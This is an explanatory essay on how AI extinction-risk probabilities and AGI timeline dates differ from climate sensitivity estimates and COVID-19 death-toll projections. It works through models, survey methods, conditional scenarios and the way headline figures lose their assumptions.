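# How AI risk and timeline figures differ from climate and pandemic figures

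## What kinds of figures are being compared?

Arguments about climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) all rely on numbers about the future. For climate change the usual number is a temperature in 2100, for a pandemic it is a death toll, and for AI there are two. An AI risk probability, often called p(doom), is a stated chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. An AI timeline date is the year in which AI reaches some defined level of ability. That level is very often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work, though there is no agreed test for it.

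These numbers mostly reach the public as headline figures, which are single numbers given without their method, range or conditions. Whether "2.9°C" and "3%" are the same kind of figure depends on the quantity, period and assumptions behind each, but without those details they can seem to be.

### Five examples

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research for governments, put it at about 3°C in 2021, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The figure applies whenever a doubling happens, so it includes no date and no assumption about how much coal people will burn.

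A projection of warming by 2100 needs an assumption about future coal use. Modellers supply it through a scenario, a set of assumptions about the future that the projection takes as given. They published seven new scenarios in 2026 for the next round of IPCC reports. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran all seven through a simple climate model and got 2.9°C above the 1850–1900 average for the "medium" scenario, with a 5–95% range of 2.2 to 3.9°C. The medium scenario assumes that climate policies stay as they were in 2025. It leaves out governments' Paris Agreement pledges and any net-zero targets not backed by legislation.

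Epidemic death tolls can work the same way. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments imposed no controls and nobody changed their behaviour. The team called that condition unlikely. This is probably still the most famous epidemic projection.

One example of an AI risk probability comes from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that the median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting ordinary events. The question specified no scenario, so each participant had to account for whatever they expected companies,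 researchers and governments to do about the danger.

The timeline example comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Grace's team told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. AI can change a lot in three years, so 2047 is best read as what researchers believed in 2023.

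| Kind of figure | Example | What it states | Period | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | 3°C (likely range 2.5–4°C) | Eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide | No calendar date; the climate takes centuries to settle | Carbon dioxide doubles and stays there |
| Warming under a scenario | 2.9°C (5–95% range 2.2–3.9°C) | Rise in global temperature above 1850–1900 | To 2100 | Climate policies stay as they were in 2025 |
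| Epidemic deaths under a scenario | 510,000 in Great Britain | Deaths from COVID-19 | One epidemic, starting in 2020 | No controls and no voluntary change in behaviour |
| AI risk probability | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) | Chance that AI causes human extinction | To 2100 | No stated scenario; each forecaster's own expectations |
| AI timeline date | 2047 | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | From 2023, open-ended | Science continues without major disruption |

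### Forecasts and conditional projections

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, all things considered. A conditional projection is a statement of what would happen if certain assumptions held, without claiming that they will hold. The 2.9°C and 510,000 figures are conditional projections, and the 3% figure is a forecast. The 2047 figure is nearly a forecast, because its only condition, that there is no major disruption to science, rules out fairly little.

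Climate scientists carefully distinguish projections from predictions, at least in their glossaries. In the IPCC's definition, reproduced in *climate projection*, an entry in the Loterre scientific terminology database, a projection depends on social and technological assumptions "that may or may not be realized". Warin and Bisson (2026), in *AI-assisted longitudinal comparison of scenario knowledge representation in IPCC synthesis reports*, describe the panel's scenarios as what-if explorations rather than forecasts. Other sources use the terms differently. A US government page of *Frequently Asked Questions* separates the two mainly by time span, with predictions covering months to a few years and projections covering the long run. The dependence on a scenario matters more here, because people can start treating a projection as unconditional while the number stays the same. According to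 the World Bank's glossary, a projection becomes a prediction once someone calls it "most likely".

The scenario developers assign no probability to any of the seven scenarios, Hausfather reports, and they warn that the real future might fall outside the whole set. They say that the medium scenario is not the most likely one. It is more like a baseline, a scenario without added policy that researchers use to measure the effect of a policy. The IPCC (2014) called baselines "counterfactual constructions" for the same reason.

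One research group can publish several warming figures on the same day without contradicting itself, because each figure assumes different government action. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.7°C in 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, 2.1°C if they also meet their binding long-term targets, and 1.9°C if they deliver everything they have announced.

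The relation between the two kinds of statement is simple to write down. If a list of scenarios covered every possible future without overlap, then

P(warming above 3°C) = the sum, over all scenarios, of P(above 3°C given the scenario) × P(the scenario).

A climate model supplies the first factor in each product, and a forecaster supplies the second from their views on politics, technology and economics. Suppose (these numbers are made up) the chance of passing 3°C is 45% with frozen policies and 5% with much stronger ones. Using the same climate science, a forecaster who thinks the two futures are equally likely gets an overall chance of 25%, while one who thinks strong policies are four times as likely as frozen ones gets 13%.

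Changing the condition alone can change a headline figure substantially. Hausfather ran the highest scenario of the previous generation and the highest of the new one through the same climate model, and projected warming in 2100 fell from about 4.7°C to 3.3°C. The only change was in the emissions that scenario builders thought plausible as a worst case.

An AI risk probability of the tournament kind corresponds to the left-hand side of the equation. Anyone who states one has also, at least implicitly, assigned probabilities to the scenarios, including how fast developers move and how strictly governments regulate them. Two people can give 3% and 0.38% because they disagree about the technology, or only because they disagree about the politics, and a reader can't tell which from the numbers alone.

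### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Some probabilities are frequencies in the world. The infection fatality rate, for example, is the number of people who die of an infection divided by the number infected, though counting the infected is harder than it sounds. An insurer also uses a frequency, taken from similar past drivers, to price a driver's accident risk. Those past drivers are the reference class, which the insurer can narrow by age or type of car.

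A subjective probability expresses a person's degree of belief as a number, whether or not a model supports it, and can be about an event that has never happened. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI has no usable reference class, but concedes that this is a matter of degree and that no event has a single correct class. It contrasts AI with asteroid strikes. Nobody has recorded a civilisation-ending impact either, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to large ones using a physical relation between size and frequency.

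The percentages in a climate projection are harder to classify. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Thermometer* describes its figures as medians, so there is a 50% chance of more warming than stated if the world follows the given emissions path. Climate Action Tracker's *Global emissions and temperature* explains that the group runs one simple climate model many times and calculates the percentages from the collection of results. The 50% is a frequency among those model runs, but because there will be only one twenty-first century, it becomes a degree of belief, produced by a model calibrated to evidence, when applied to the actual planet.

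### Ranges, and what they leave out

A point estimate is a single value, while a distribution spreads probability over all the possible values. The 2.9°C is the middle of a distribution that reaches 3.9°C at its 95% mark, and someone planning sea walls may care far more about the second number. Timeline dates also come from distributions. The survey that gave a 50% chance by 2047 also gave a 10% chance by 2027, so a headline could honestly use either year.

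A range can also describe disagreement between people. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more, so the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. That range doesn't show how unsure each expert was.

Even a proper distribution covers only what its makers allowed to vary. Hausfather used 841 versions of the same climate model, with settings chosen to match past warming, the heat taken up by the oceans and the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity. The spread of results reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters, since every version uses the same equations. Previous generations of full climate models ran these scenarios with carbon dioxide concentrations set in advance, so their projected ranges left out uncertainty about how much carbon the land and sea will absorb. The new generation calculates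 concentrations from emissions, so its ranges will include that uncertainty.

Uncertainty about which model is right is harder to put into a range. Giving the same question to different models reveals some of it. Imperial College London's *"Large uncertainties" over warming outcomes from current climate policies* reports that researchers did this for current climate policies and national pledges, using a varied set of models of the economy and energy system, and found a wide range of warming outcomes. In Skeptical Science's tally, published central estimates for current policies ran from 2.4 to 2.9°C in 2025. Some of that gap comes from different readings of "current policies" rather than from different models. The International Energy Agency produced both a 2.5°C estimate and the 2.9°C one, using two different scenarios.

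Comparing models does not account for the chance that all of them are wrong in the same way. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that no model can estimate the probability that it is mistaken. Anyone who allows for that possibility therefore has to add a judgement from outside the model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the essay quotes, thinks the possibility of error often dominates the assessment of unlikely but very destructive events. In the most extreme case, called deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities to put into it.

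### How a number loses its condition

Suppose a modelling team projects that a new strain of influenza would kill 200,000 people in the country by spring, with a range of 90,000 to 400,000, if nobody changes their behaviour and no vaccine arrives. A newspaper prints "New flu could kill 200,000". A week later a minister tells parliament that experts expect 200,000 deaths. Nobody has quite lied, but a conditional projection has become a forecast and lost its range. Schools then close, people stay at home, and 30,000 die. A columnist writes that the experts were wrong by a factor of almost seven, although the team's figure applied only if nobody changed their behaviour and no vaccine arrived.

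Headlines about the same climate report can give different warming figures because the figures assume different policies. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their pledges and keep up similar efforts (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). Daily Sabah's headline, *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, used the pledges figure, while Presse Augsburg's, *Erde steuert laut UN-Bericht auf 2,8 Grad Erwärmung zu* ("Earth heading for 2.8 degrees of warming, according to UN report"), used the figure for current policies. "On course" is an odd way to describe the lower figure, since it depends on every government keeping its pledges. Both articles give the conditions in the text, but a reader who saw only the headlines would think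 one of them was wrong.

A number separated from its condition can become an anchor, a starting value from which later estimates and policy arguments move too little. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, though the wheel obviously had no bearing on the question. In the influenza story, suppose new data halve the estimated fatality rate. With everything else unchanged, the projection should drop from 200,000 to 100,000. But after hearing the old figure for a month, the public may settle on 150,000, and the argument over hospital beds will start from there. If the condition had stayed with the number, people would have known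 when to drop the old figure altogether.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises a similar worry about the tournament medians. The organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, since nobody can wait until 2100 to score them. In any repeat under the same rule, even an unbiased participant who wants to win has a reason to stay near the published 3% or 0.38%, and this incentive holds later estimates in place as well as a bias would.

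People can also start to treat a target as a sharp threshold. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a long-time climate practitioner, describes how many people came to see the 1.5°C goal as a cliff edge, although climate science identifies many thresholds at different temperatures. The writer thinks the same thing is starting to happen with the arrival date of AGI.

### Three claimed differences

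People who object to comparing AI figures with climate and pandemic figures usually rely on one or more of three claims. The most common is that AI figures are subjective, whereas the other figures come from data and tested models. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes subjective probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Climate researchers share a published set of scenarios, and the IPCC assesses their work. Another claim is that AI has no agreed scenarios and no comparable body. *Notes from the other existential risk* makes the milder claim that climate science spent years building a consensus that reassured policymakers, while people working on AI safety are still trying to build theirs and may not have enough time.

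The figures also differ in how they can be resolved, meaning judged right or wrong by a stated rule. Epidemic forecasts can be checked against deaths within months, and warming projections against measured temperatures over decades. The date in an AI timeline forecast can pass while people still dispute whether that year's machines meet the forecast's definition. A forecast of human extinction could not be scored if it came true, because no one would be alive to do so.

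## Where do climate and pandemic figures come from?

Climate sensitivity and Imperial College's projection of 510,000 deaths both count as figures from tested models, and anyone with a calculator can roughly reproduce them. Doing so also shows where the physics or epidemiology was not enough and someone had to make a judgement.

### Climate sensitivity as a division

The Earth gains heat from sunlight and loses it by radiating infrared light to space. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the outgoing infrared, so if its concentration suddenly doubled, the planet would gain more heat than it lost. Climate scientists call this initial imbalance the forcing, F, and measure it in watts per square metre. The planet then warms, and because warmer things radiate more, the imbalance shrinks. The feedback parameter, λ, is the extra heat that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. It works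 like the stiffness of a spring, a comparison that Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, also use. After T degrees of warming, the remaining imbalance is

N = F − λT.

Warming stops when N reaches zero, which happens at T = F/λ. If F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, then that T is the climate sensitivity. (Climate scientists usually write λ as a negative number and add a minus sign to the formula, which comes to the same thing.)

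The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) puts F, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, at 3.93 watts per square metre. If only the planet's temperature changed, the planet would radiate an extra 3.22 watts per square metre to space for each degree of warming, and the sensitivity would be 3.93/3.22, or 1.2°C. Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity* gives about 1°C for carbon dioxide on its own.

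Other things do change, though. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and this cuts the heat loss by 1.30 watts per degree, after allowing for a partly offsetting change in how temperature falls with height. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight and take off another 0.35. Clouds take off 0.42, and a few minor effects put back 0.01. So

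λ = 3.22 − 1.30 − 0.35 − 0.42 + 0.01 = 1.16,

and the sensitivity is 3.93/1.16, or 3.4°C. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, so this division can't be the whole of its method.

### Why the upper tail is long

Clouds are the least certain item in that sum. The IPCC thinks it very likely (at least a 90% chance) that their contribution is between −0.10 and +0.94, which is 0.52 either side of the central value. If everything else stays the same, the formula gives sensitivities of 2.3°C and 6.1°C for the two ends of that range. The first is about 1°C below the central 3.4°C and the second is almost 3°C above it, even though the uncertainty about clouds was symmetrical.

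The same thing happens with the IPCC's range for the feedback parameter as a whole:

| Feedback parameter λ (watts per square metre per degree) | Place in the IPCC's range for λ | Climate sensitivity, 3.93/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | Upper end of "very likely" range | 2.2°C |
| 1.54 | Upper end of "likely" range | 2.6°C |
| 1.16 | Central value | 3.4°C |
| 0.78 | Lower end of "likely" range | 5.0°C |
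| 0.51 | Lower end of "very likely" range | 7.7°C |

This happens because the calculation divides by λ. Lowering λ from 1.81 to 1.71 adds 0.1°C to the estimated warming, while lowering it from 0.61 to 0.51 adds 1.3°C. When λ is small, the planet sheds little extra heat per degree of warming, so it has to warm a lot before it balances, and a small error in λ makes a large difference to the estimate.

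Wagner and Zeckhauser, in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty*, count this skew among the major uncertainties about climate sensitivity. They are concerned mainly with the high values, since science can rule out the low ones. Detlef van Vuuren, a Dutch scenario researcher, told Carbon Brief (2026) that although modellers have dropped the old highest emissions scenario, nobody can yet rule out the warming once associated with it, because warming also depends on climate sensitivity.

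### Combining three kinds of evidence

To cut down the upper tail, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from adding up feedbacks. Sherwood's team of 25 scientists, working under the World Climate Research Programme, used three kinds of evidence.

Process understanding, the kind of evidence used in the sum above, comes from observations and models of how clouds, water vapour and ice respond to warming. The instrumental record covers the warming measured since the nineteenth century. It is weaker evidence against high sensitivities than one might expect, because air pollution particles reflect sunlight and have offset an uncertain amount of warming, and because the oceans have not yet warmed in the pattern they would eventually settle into. The planet could therefore have warmed fairly little in the twentieth century even if sensitivity is high. Evidence from past climates consists mainly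 of reconstructions of temperatures and their causes, such as lower carbon dioxide and larger ice sheets. The cooling at the Last Glacial Maximum, about 20,000 years ago, is the strongest evidence against a sensitivity above 4.5°C. A sensitivity below 2°C is hard to reconcile with any of the three kinds of evidence.

Sherwood and colleagues combined the evidence with Bayes's rule, which in this case comes close to

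P(λ given all the evidence) ∝ P(λ given the process evidence) × P(instrumental record given λ) × P(past climates given λ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A made-up example with only three possible sensitivities shows how it works:

| Sensitivity | Chance on process evidence alone | Chance of seeing the instrumental record, if this value is true | Chance of seeing the past-climate evidence, if this value is true | Product | Combined chance |
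|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 9% |
| 3°C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 80% |
| 5°C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.024 | 11% |

None of the three columns of evidence is strong on its own, but together they raise the chance of 3°C from 50% to 80%. Without the past-climate column, the other two would raise it only to 58%.

The real calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 5–95% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. When the team tried other plausible assumptions, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C and the 5–95% range within 2.0 to 5.7°C.

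Several of those assumptions were judgements. Multiplying the columns is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. The team judged that they largely are, but it used climate models to help interpret all three and warns that an error in the models could count more than once. A Bayesian calculation also needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence. The prior hardly matters when the evidence is strong enough, but Sherwood and colleagues say that the evidence on climate sensitivity is not yet that strong. In their main calculation, they treated every value of each feedback as equally probable at the start. As a test, they instead treated every sensitivity up to 20°C as equally probable. The second prior favours high sensitivities more than the first because sensitivity is calculated by division, even though both priors seem neutral.

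The team also had to choose a definition of sensitivity. They based it on the first 150 years after a hypothetical sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, extrapolated until the heat flows balance, because that is more relevant to this century than the full equilibrium reached after the deep ocean catches up. In climate models, the full equilibrium warming averages only 6% more, though the team put an uncertainty of 20% either way on that conversion.

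### From the evidence to the IPCC's range

The IPCC drew on this study and others. It assessed each kind of evidence, compared the results and agreed on the familiar 3°C, with a likely range (at least a 66% chance) of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. These figures are close to Sherwood's, but they are rounder and the ranges are a little wider. They came from expert judgement rather than a single calculation. The upper limit of 5°C is reasonable, since it falls between the 4.7°C of Sherwood's main calculation and the 5.7°C of the most pessimistic test.

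In *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy* (2014), the statistician Rougier and the climate scientist Crucifix argue that probabilities about future climate can only be personal degrees of belief, because the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. They complain that the IPCC's guidance to its authors on handling uncertainty never defined "probability". They suggest asking anyone who states a probability whether they would bet at those odds. A committee's range fits this test poorly because "no one owns the judgements" in an IPCC report, so a scientist can quote the range without believing it and loses nothing if it is wrong.

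The essay is polemical, as its authors admit. Sherwood and colleagues have since answered part of the complaint by stating that their probabilities describe uncertain beliefs and calling some of their choices "unavoidably subjective". But Rougier and Crucifix seem right that a likely range for climate sensitivity expresses a subjective probability, though a great deal of physics has narrowed the range.

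### Four decades of 1.5 to 4.5°C

The best-known range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5°C, predates the IPCC. A US National Research Council panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney set it in 1979, without giving a probability that the true value lay inside it. The climate modeller Syukuro Manabe recalled, in a 2004 *Science* article by Richard Kerr, that Charney had one model that gave about 2°C and another that gave about 4°C, and that he allowed half a degree of error on each side.

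The IPCC then kept the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C until its fourth assessment in 2007. Wagner and Zeckhauser recount that the panel narrowed it to 2 to 4.5°C that year and widened it back in 2013. It is odd that the range ended up the same after decades of major changes in computers, satellites and climate models.

Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in *Anchoring devices in science for policy* (1998) that scientists had kept the numbers but changed what they meant. Lahn retells the history in *Boundary Objects*. Modellers first used the response to doubled carbon dioxide as a convenient way to compare models. Then assessment reports needed a short summary for governments, and the spread between models became an estimate of how sensitive the planet itself is. Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC, gave governments the range as one of his main messages at the first UN climate conference in Berlin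 in 1995. Policymakers now wanted a better estimate of the planet's sensitivity, which gave scientists a new reason to pursue one.

On this account, the range lasted because people could use it without agreeing on exactly what it was. Modellers could treat it as an open research question while negotiators treated it as a known fact. Changing the range would have disturbed that arrangement, and no single finding forced a change. In 1990, for example, the models that the IPCC surveyed gave values from 1.9 to 5.2°C, but the panel still reported 1.5 to 4.5°C. The range's meaning kept changing after van der Sluijs and colleagues wrote. In 2013 the IPCC assigned it a probability of at least 66%, although it originally had no probability attached.

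The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Carbon Brief that Charney's panel knew so little that its range should have been far wider. In this more flattering explanation, scientists have since learned more about the climate and begun counting uncertainties that the panel missed, and the effects of these two improvements on the range have roughly cancelled out.

Both explanations could easily be true. The IPCC narrowed the range in 2007, reversed that change in 2013 and adopted a new range in 2021, which suggests that it would move the numbers when it thought the evidence required it. The old range was also reasonable, given that the current likely range lies entirely inside it. But its stability didn't show that the science had settled on it. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) raises a related concern about the IPCC's habit of reporting agreed estimates,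 warning that policymakers anchor on the expected outcome and then hear too little about the extremes.

### A compartment model of an epidemic

The basic epidemic model is younger than the physics of carbon dioxide but just as short. It sorts the population into compartments: susceptible people (a share s of the population), infected people (i) and recovered people (r), who can no longer catch the disease. People who die go into the last group too, since they also stop spreading it. Each day, the model moves some people along:

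ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

Here β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who stop being infectious each day. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R₀, the number of people one case infects at the start of the epidemic.

The model also gives the total number of people who ever catch the disease. Dividing the first equation by the third removes both time and i, and leaves ds/dr = −R₀s. The solution, for an epidemic that starts with almost everyone susceptible, is s = e^(−R₀r). At the end nobody is infected, so if z is the share who caught the disease, then r = z and s = 1 − z. That gives the final-size equation,

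1 − z = e^(−R₀z).

The equation can't be solved for z with ordinary functions, but repeated guessing works well. With R₀ = 2.4, a guess of 50% on the right-hand side gives 70%. Using 70% as the next guess gives 81%, and repeating the step gives 86%, then 87%, until the answers settle at 88%.

The 88% is more than the share needed for herd immunity. New infections start to decline once each case infects fewer than one other person on average, which happens when 1 − 1/2.4, or 58%, of people have had the disease. But many people are still infectious at that point, and the epidemic infects another 30% of the population before it dies out.

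### Rebuilding the 510,000

*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), better known as Report 9, used a much more elaborate model that simulates individual people. The program, later released as CovidSim, uses census and other data to place people in households, schools and workplaces, and passes the virus between them when they meet. In the simulation, about a third of transmission takes place at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere.

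The team took R₀ = 2.4 from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and an infection fatality rate of 0.9% from an analysis of Chinese cases, adjusted for the ages of people in Great Britain. With no controls and no change in behaviour, the virus infected 81% of the simulated population. The final-size equation gives 88%, probably because it ignores the clustering of real contacts, in which someone who catches the virus from their family keeps meeting family members who have already had it.

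Great Britain had about 65 million people, so a rough version of the death toll is

65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000.

This estimate is about 7% below the published 510,000, which is close for three rounded numbers multiplied without a simulation. The simple equation's 88% gives 514,000, but its closer match is luck. The complicated parts of the program therefore have little effect on the 510,000, which is mostly population times the share infected times the fatality rate.

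In the rough version, the fatality rate matters most. The team's 95% interval for it was 0.4 to 1.4%, which gives about 210,000 to 740,000 deaths with 81% infected. Raising R₀ from 2.0 to 2.6 increased the toll in the team's own runs only from 410,000 to 550,000, because most people catch the virus at either value. The 510,000 figure excludes any extra deaths from hospitals running out of room.

Report 9 was written to compare responses, and its other estimates were far lower. Mitigation meant slowing the epidemic without stopping it. Isolating cases and quarantining their households for three months, and distancing the over-70s for four, roughly halved projected deaths to about 250,000, but demand for intensive care still peaked at eight times capacity. Suppression meant pushing the reproduction number below 1 and keeping it there, with distancing for everybody and further measures switched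 on and off depending on how full intensive care was. At R₀ = 2.4, projected deaths under suppression ranged from 8,700 to 98,000 over two years, depending on which measures the government used and how early it triggered them.

Unlike the 510,000 figure, these lower figures depended on assumptions about how people would respond to restrictions. The team assumed that 70% of households would comply with case isolation and 50% with quarantine, that distancing would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75%, and that contact within households would rise by 25%. They called their assumptions plausible and mostly pessimistic, but in March 2020 nobody had tried such measures in a modern country for long enough to know whether they were right.

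### How the condition fell off

Ferguson and colleagues called the conditions for their figure of 510,000 deaths unlikely, and wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even without orders. But a few lines after stating the conditions, they described the scenario simply as "an unmitigated epidemic", in which they "would predict" 510,000 deaths, and their graph of hospital demand labels it "Do nothing".

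Journalists shortened the condition further. The health news site Medical Brief reported that the virus would have caused 510,000 deaths in Britain "if no action had been taken". Most readers would take "action" to mean government action, and so credit the government with preventing every death short of 510,000. But frightened people would have prevented some of those deaths by staying at home without being told to. Nobody knows how many, which is a good reason to treat the 510,000 as a baseline but doesn't justify leaving the condition out.

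### What uncertain inputs did to CovidSim

In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (2021), Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues varied many inputs at once, whereas Report 9 had varied a few at a time. They counted 940 inputs, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19. With help from the Imperial team and some exploratory runs, they picked the 19 that affected the results most. They gave each a range of values and ran the program about 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

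Report 9 had estimated 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The average across the new runs was almost double that, and the distribution had a long upper tail, with a small chance of five or six times Report 9's figure. Edeling and colleagues also found that the relative spread of the results was three times that of the inputs in the stricter scenario and twice that of the inputs in the looser one. If the inputs typically varied by 20% around their averages, the deaths would vary by about 60% in the stricter scenario.

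Three inputs accounted for between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. One was biological, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The other two, how much social distancing reduced contacts and how long people waited before isolating, depend on people's behavior.

Neither distribution captured the real death count well, and the stricter scenario clearly underestimated it. The simulated epidemics started too slowly, and the scenarios did not match what the country did. So the error was partly in the scenario and perhaps in the structure of the program, where varying the 19 inputs would not reveal it. Edeling and colleagues point out that Report 9 never claimed its settings would match the deaths of the following months. They tested only suppression, so their results don't directly apply to the 510,000 figure, which assumes no distancing or isolation.

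### Experts without a program

Some of the pandemic's early figures came from expert elicitation, a structured way of getting subjective probabilities from specialists. McAndrew and Reich surveyed specialists in infectious disease modelling 13 times between February and May 2020 and averaged their probabilities (*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022). The surveys were useful because few public predictions from computer models were available for the United States at the time.

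Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) tested that kind of judgement in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* They asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public four questions about the pandemic's effects by the end of 2020. Everyone gave a best guess and a range with a 75% chance of containing the truth. If the experts were well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often things happen, their ranges should have contained about three of the four answers, but they contained 1.8 on average.

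The experts mostly guessed too low. They still did better than the public, including the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test, so their knowledge helped, but it also made them too confident. April 2020 was an especially hard time to forecast, with the first wave near its peak and the second still to come, and one survey of one country can't establish how overconfident epidemiologists are in general. The experts were also not clearly worse than computer models. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three direct comparisons, in which people were generally better than models at predicting cases over short periods, but models were better at predicting COVID-19 deaths.

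### How much of it is a model?

It is fair to describe climate sensitivity as coming from a physical model, but the range also depends on judgement about how far to trust each kind of evidence. This judgement matters most at the top of the range, where the evidence is thinnest and the division magnifies every error. The use of judgement doesn't make every opinion credible. Someone who believes in a sensitivity of 1°C has to explain away the evidence from water vapour, the warming so far and the depth of the last ice age.

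The estimate of 510,000 deaths is also well described as the output of an epidemiological model. At a fatality rate of 0.9%, the virus could have killed at most 585,000 of 65 million people, even if it had infected everyone, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. Anyone defending a toll of five million would have had to defend a higher fatality rate, which researchers can measure.

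The description fits less well as the figures become more realistic. Report 9 could base its figure of 510,000 deaths so heavily on mechanism because it assumed that people wouldn't change their behaviour, much as climate sensitivity leaves out how much coal people burn. When behaviour is allowed to vary, the same virus with the same fatality rate kills anywhere from 8,700 to 510,000 people in the report, depending on governments' choices and on guesses about compliance. Publishing a projected death toll can also change behaviour by keeping people at home, whereas publishing an estimate of climate sensitivity doesn't affect the sensitivity itself.

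Climate and pandemic figures also depend on judgement, so its presence alone doesn't set AI figures apart. If there is a difference of kind, it must lie in how much there is to check the judgement against, and even the two established fields differ quite a bit in that respect.

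## What are AI risk probabilities based on?

Estimates of climate sensitivity and the projection of 510,000 pandemic deaths combine judgement with models that other researchers can rerun. Most AI risk probabilities come from asking people what they think, so the results depend heavily on who answers and how the question describes the disaster.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The 2047 date came from its 2023 round, which Katja Grace and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The survey also asked how likely AI progress is to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question has no deadline, and it includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

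*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 survey answers, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. For example, ten people answering 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70% would have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.3%, and the last two people would account for nearly three-quarters of that mean. A headline writer could honestly use either 5% or 16%, though neither is a view most researchers share.

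AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* ("It isn't only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), a 2026 article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median had barely reached that figure. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a fairly small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% straight to 10%.

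AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for the 2024 round and got 2,052 responses, or about 10%. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results will overstate how worried researchers are. For example, if people who give at least a 10% risk were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the 51% of respondents who gave that answer would correspond to only 34% of the people invited. Nobody knows the real ratio, and the sample may be skewed in other ways. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that supplied the addresses. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

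### Changing the question

The 2023 survey gave different respondents different versions of the extinction question. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together.

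When a question describes a cause, people often judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman reported that people thought a deadly flood somewhere in North America was less likely than a California earthquake that caused a deadly flood. The earthquake makes the flood easier to imagine, and the phrase "inability to control" may do the same for extinction in questions about AI.

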